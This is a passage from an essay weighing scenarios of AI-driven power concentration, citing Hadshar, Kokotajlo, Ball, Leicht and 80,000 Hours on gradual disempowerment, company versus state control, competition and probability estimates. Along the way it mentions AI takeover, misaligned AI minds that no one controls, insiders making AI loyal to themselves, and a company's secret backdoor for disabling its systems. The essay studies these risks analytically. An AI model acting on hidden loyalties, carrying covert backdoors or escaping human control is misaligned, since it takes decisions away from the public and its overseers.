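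Qureshi found it hard to see why people who had campaigned for decades to win political power would let it go. Hadshar replied that nobody would ask them to, and that they would keep the vote while it gradually stopped deciding anything important. Her reply is reasonable but hard to test, because the same election could be evidence of a healthy democracy or of one in which votes decide little. The share of public revenue that comes from AI companies, which features in Apex's story, would be easier to measure. If that share stayed small, governments would still depend on their citizens' work and taxes.

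The two camps disagree less than this suggests. When Qureshi pressed her, Hadshar agreed that powerful people deliberately seeking control are more worrying than impersonal forces, and said we would probably get a world in which people do seek it. She expects the dangers to reinforce one another, because people who have lost their economic leverage and can't follow events are easier to seize power from. 80,000 Hours reports that the experts it consulted disagree about whether seizures of power, economic forces or damage to public understanding matter most. It also notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, which supports the gradual view as long as a coup still needs many people.

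The remedies differ, because an alignment audit might catch OpenBrain's chief executive but would find nothing wrong with an honest system that made workers unnecessary. Hadshar leans towards remedies that help with several dangers, such as AI tools that help people understand what is going on, and giving more than one branch of government access to the best AI.

### Company or state

Some experts who worry about control over AI fear both companies and governments. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, imagines a future in which between one and ten AI minds direct almost everything. He told Rodriguez that nobody can currently decide what those minds value, because researchers haven't learned how to give AI the goals they intend. On that view, a company and a government could fight over AI that neither would control. The villain in the AI Futures Project's scenario is a company's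 chief, but the project says it could also be a head of state or a small group. It also thinks a sufficiently concerned government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

Ball starts from the opposite side, with a state that no longer needs willing soldiers or taxpayers. He wants collective action limited to a small class of serious risks and kept as modest as possible, and laws that strengthen individuals and small organisations. But he rules out domination by one company or a handful of them. He works for one of the companies his principles would leave relatively free of government control, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but not to reject it.

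In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht warns that hastily nationalising AI in the name of security could entrench concentrated power. He worries more about the period, probably years long, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when mass unemployment, conflict between countries and confused legislatures could leave institutions unable to make sensible decisions about anything. He therefore thinks most detailed policies for superintelligence written today will miss the point, and would rather protect the institutions that will have to write them later. Chan and colleagues, however, want emergency plans and legal powers now. The disagreement is largely about speed, since governments can wait to see what they are regulating if the transition takes years, but not if it follows OpenBrain's timetable.

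Shifting power between AI companies and governments may only move the danger. Hadshar points out that even alignment audits could shift power this way. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a backdoor to disable its systems if a government misused them to seize power, and an audit would remove that backdoor along with any malicious ones. Such a backdoor would itself be troubling, since the public would have to trust the company never to use it for anything else.

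### Will competition keep power spread out?

Competition might solve much of the problem without any new institution. 80,000 Hours lists the possibility that AI development shifts from expensive initial training towards using more computing power when a model answers, which could let many more companies reach the frontier. If these companies competed for customers, ordinary people would get ever better models, and differences in ability between people might shrink. AI could also make governments more transparent and direct democracy more practical by combining the preferences of millions of people.

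There is evidence for this view. Open-weight models trail the best models by months, and several teams often finished together in Intelligence Rising. Even the AI Futures Project accepts that a single group would find it harder to act against the government and the public if several developers stayed close in capability.

In both stories, though, the government ends competition because officials believe that one national project will beat China. Someone who trusts competition to protect the public therefore has to explain why a frightened government would leave it alone. Several winners might also make a deal that harms everyone else. Hadshar suggests that AI could one day enforce bargains permanently, so a few powers could divide up the world's resources and none could later break the agreement. Nobody knows whether permanent enforcement will be technically possible.

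### Putting a number on it

The AI Futures Project's team members put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent. That tenfold spread among colleagues who share a model of the future suggests they have little to base a number on. Their guesses assume that AI does not take over. Someone who thought an AI takeover had a 40 per cent chance would multiply them by 0.6, to get 1.2 to 12 per cent. The figures also leave out presidents, and the team says the probability would rise if it counted groups of conspirators.

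Asking more people wouldn't remove that difficulty, because small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answers. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047. They gave the same chance by 2116 when asked about all human occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. "Extreme concentration of power" is much vaguer than either phrase. Respondents might have in mind a dictator, a monopoly or today's distribution of wealth, so an average of their answers would mean very little. A useful question would have to specify who holds control, over what, for how long, and how hard it would be to remove them.

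Another weakness of specialist opinion is that it comes from a small group of people who read and advise one another. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem. Kastner borrowed the timetable of AI 2027, an earlier scenario that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The exercises and comments probably made AI 2027 more coherent, but a later exercise that starts from its assumptions can't confirm them.

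### What a story can establish

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, or that it isn't, as with Apex's unexplained advantage over China. It can also reveal the importance of a decision that would otherwise have seemed minor, such as who supplies a new council's advisers.

A scenario can't show that the events it describes are likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe scenarios as "plausible but not necessarily likely", and Kastner calls his one of a few that seem about equally likely to him. Adding detail makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. If a scenario needs six things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 26 per cent chance. Other scenarios could lead to the same outcome, though, so the overall risk may be higher than the probability of any one of them.

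Changing one assumption in a scenario is more informative than adding detail. A commenter on Kastner's essay asks for versions with good security against insiders, with a president in place of the chief executive, and with two or three companies of roughly equal ability. If the plot fails when OpenBrain requires two people to approve changes to its models, that rule deserves attention even if nobody can say how likely the original plot was. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* similarly uses five scenarios to find policies that work across very different futures.

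Publishing such stories is risky because they may give ideas to the people they warn about. 80,000 Hours considers detailed accounts of how someone might seize power easier to misuse than work on audits or transparency. It also fears that too much talk of power grabs could lead people who would have been content to share control to try to take it before someone else does.
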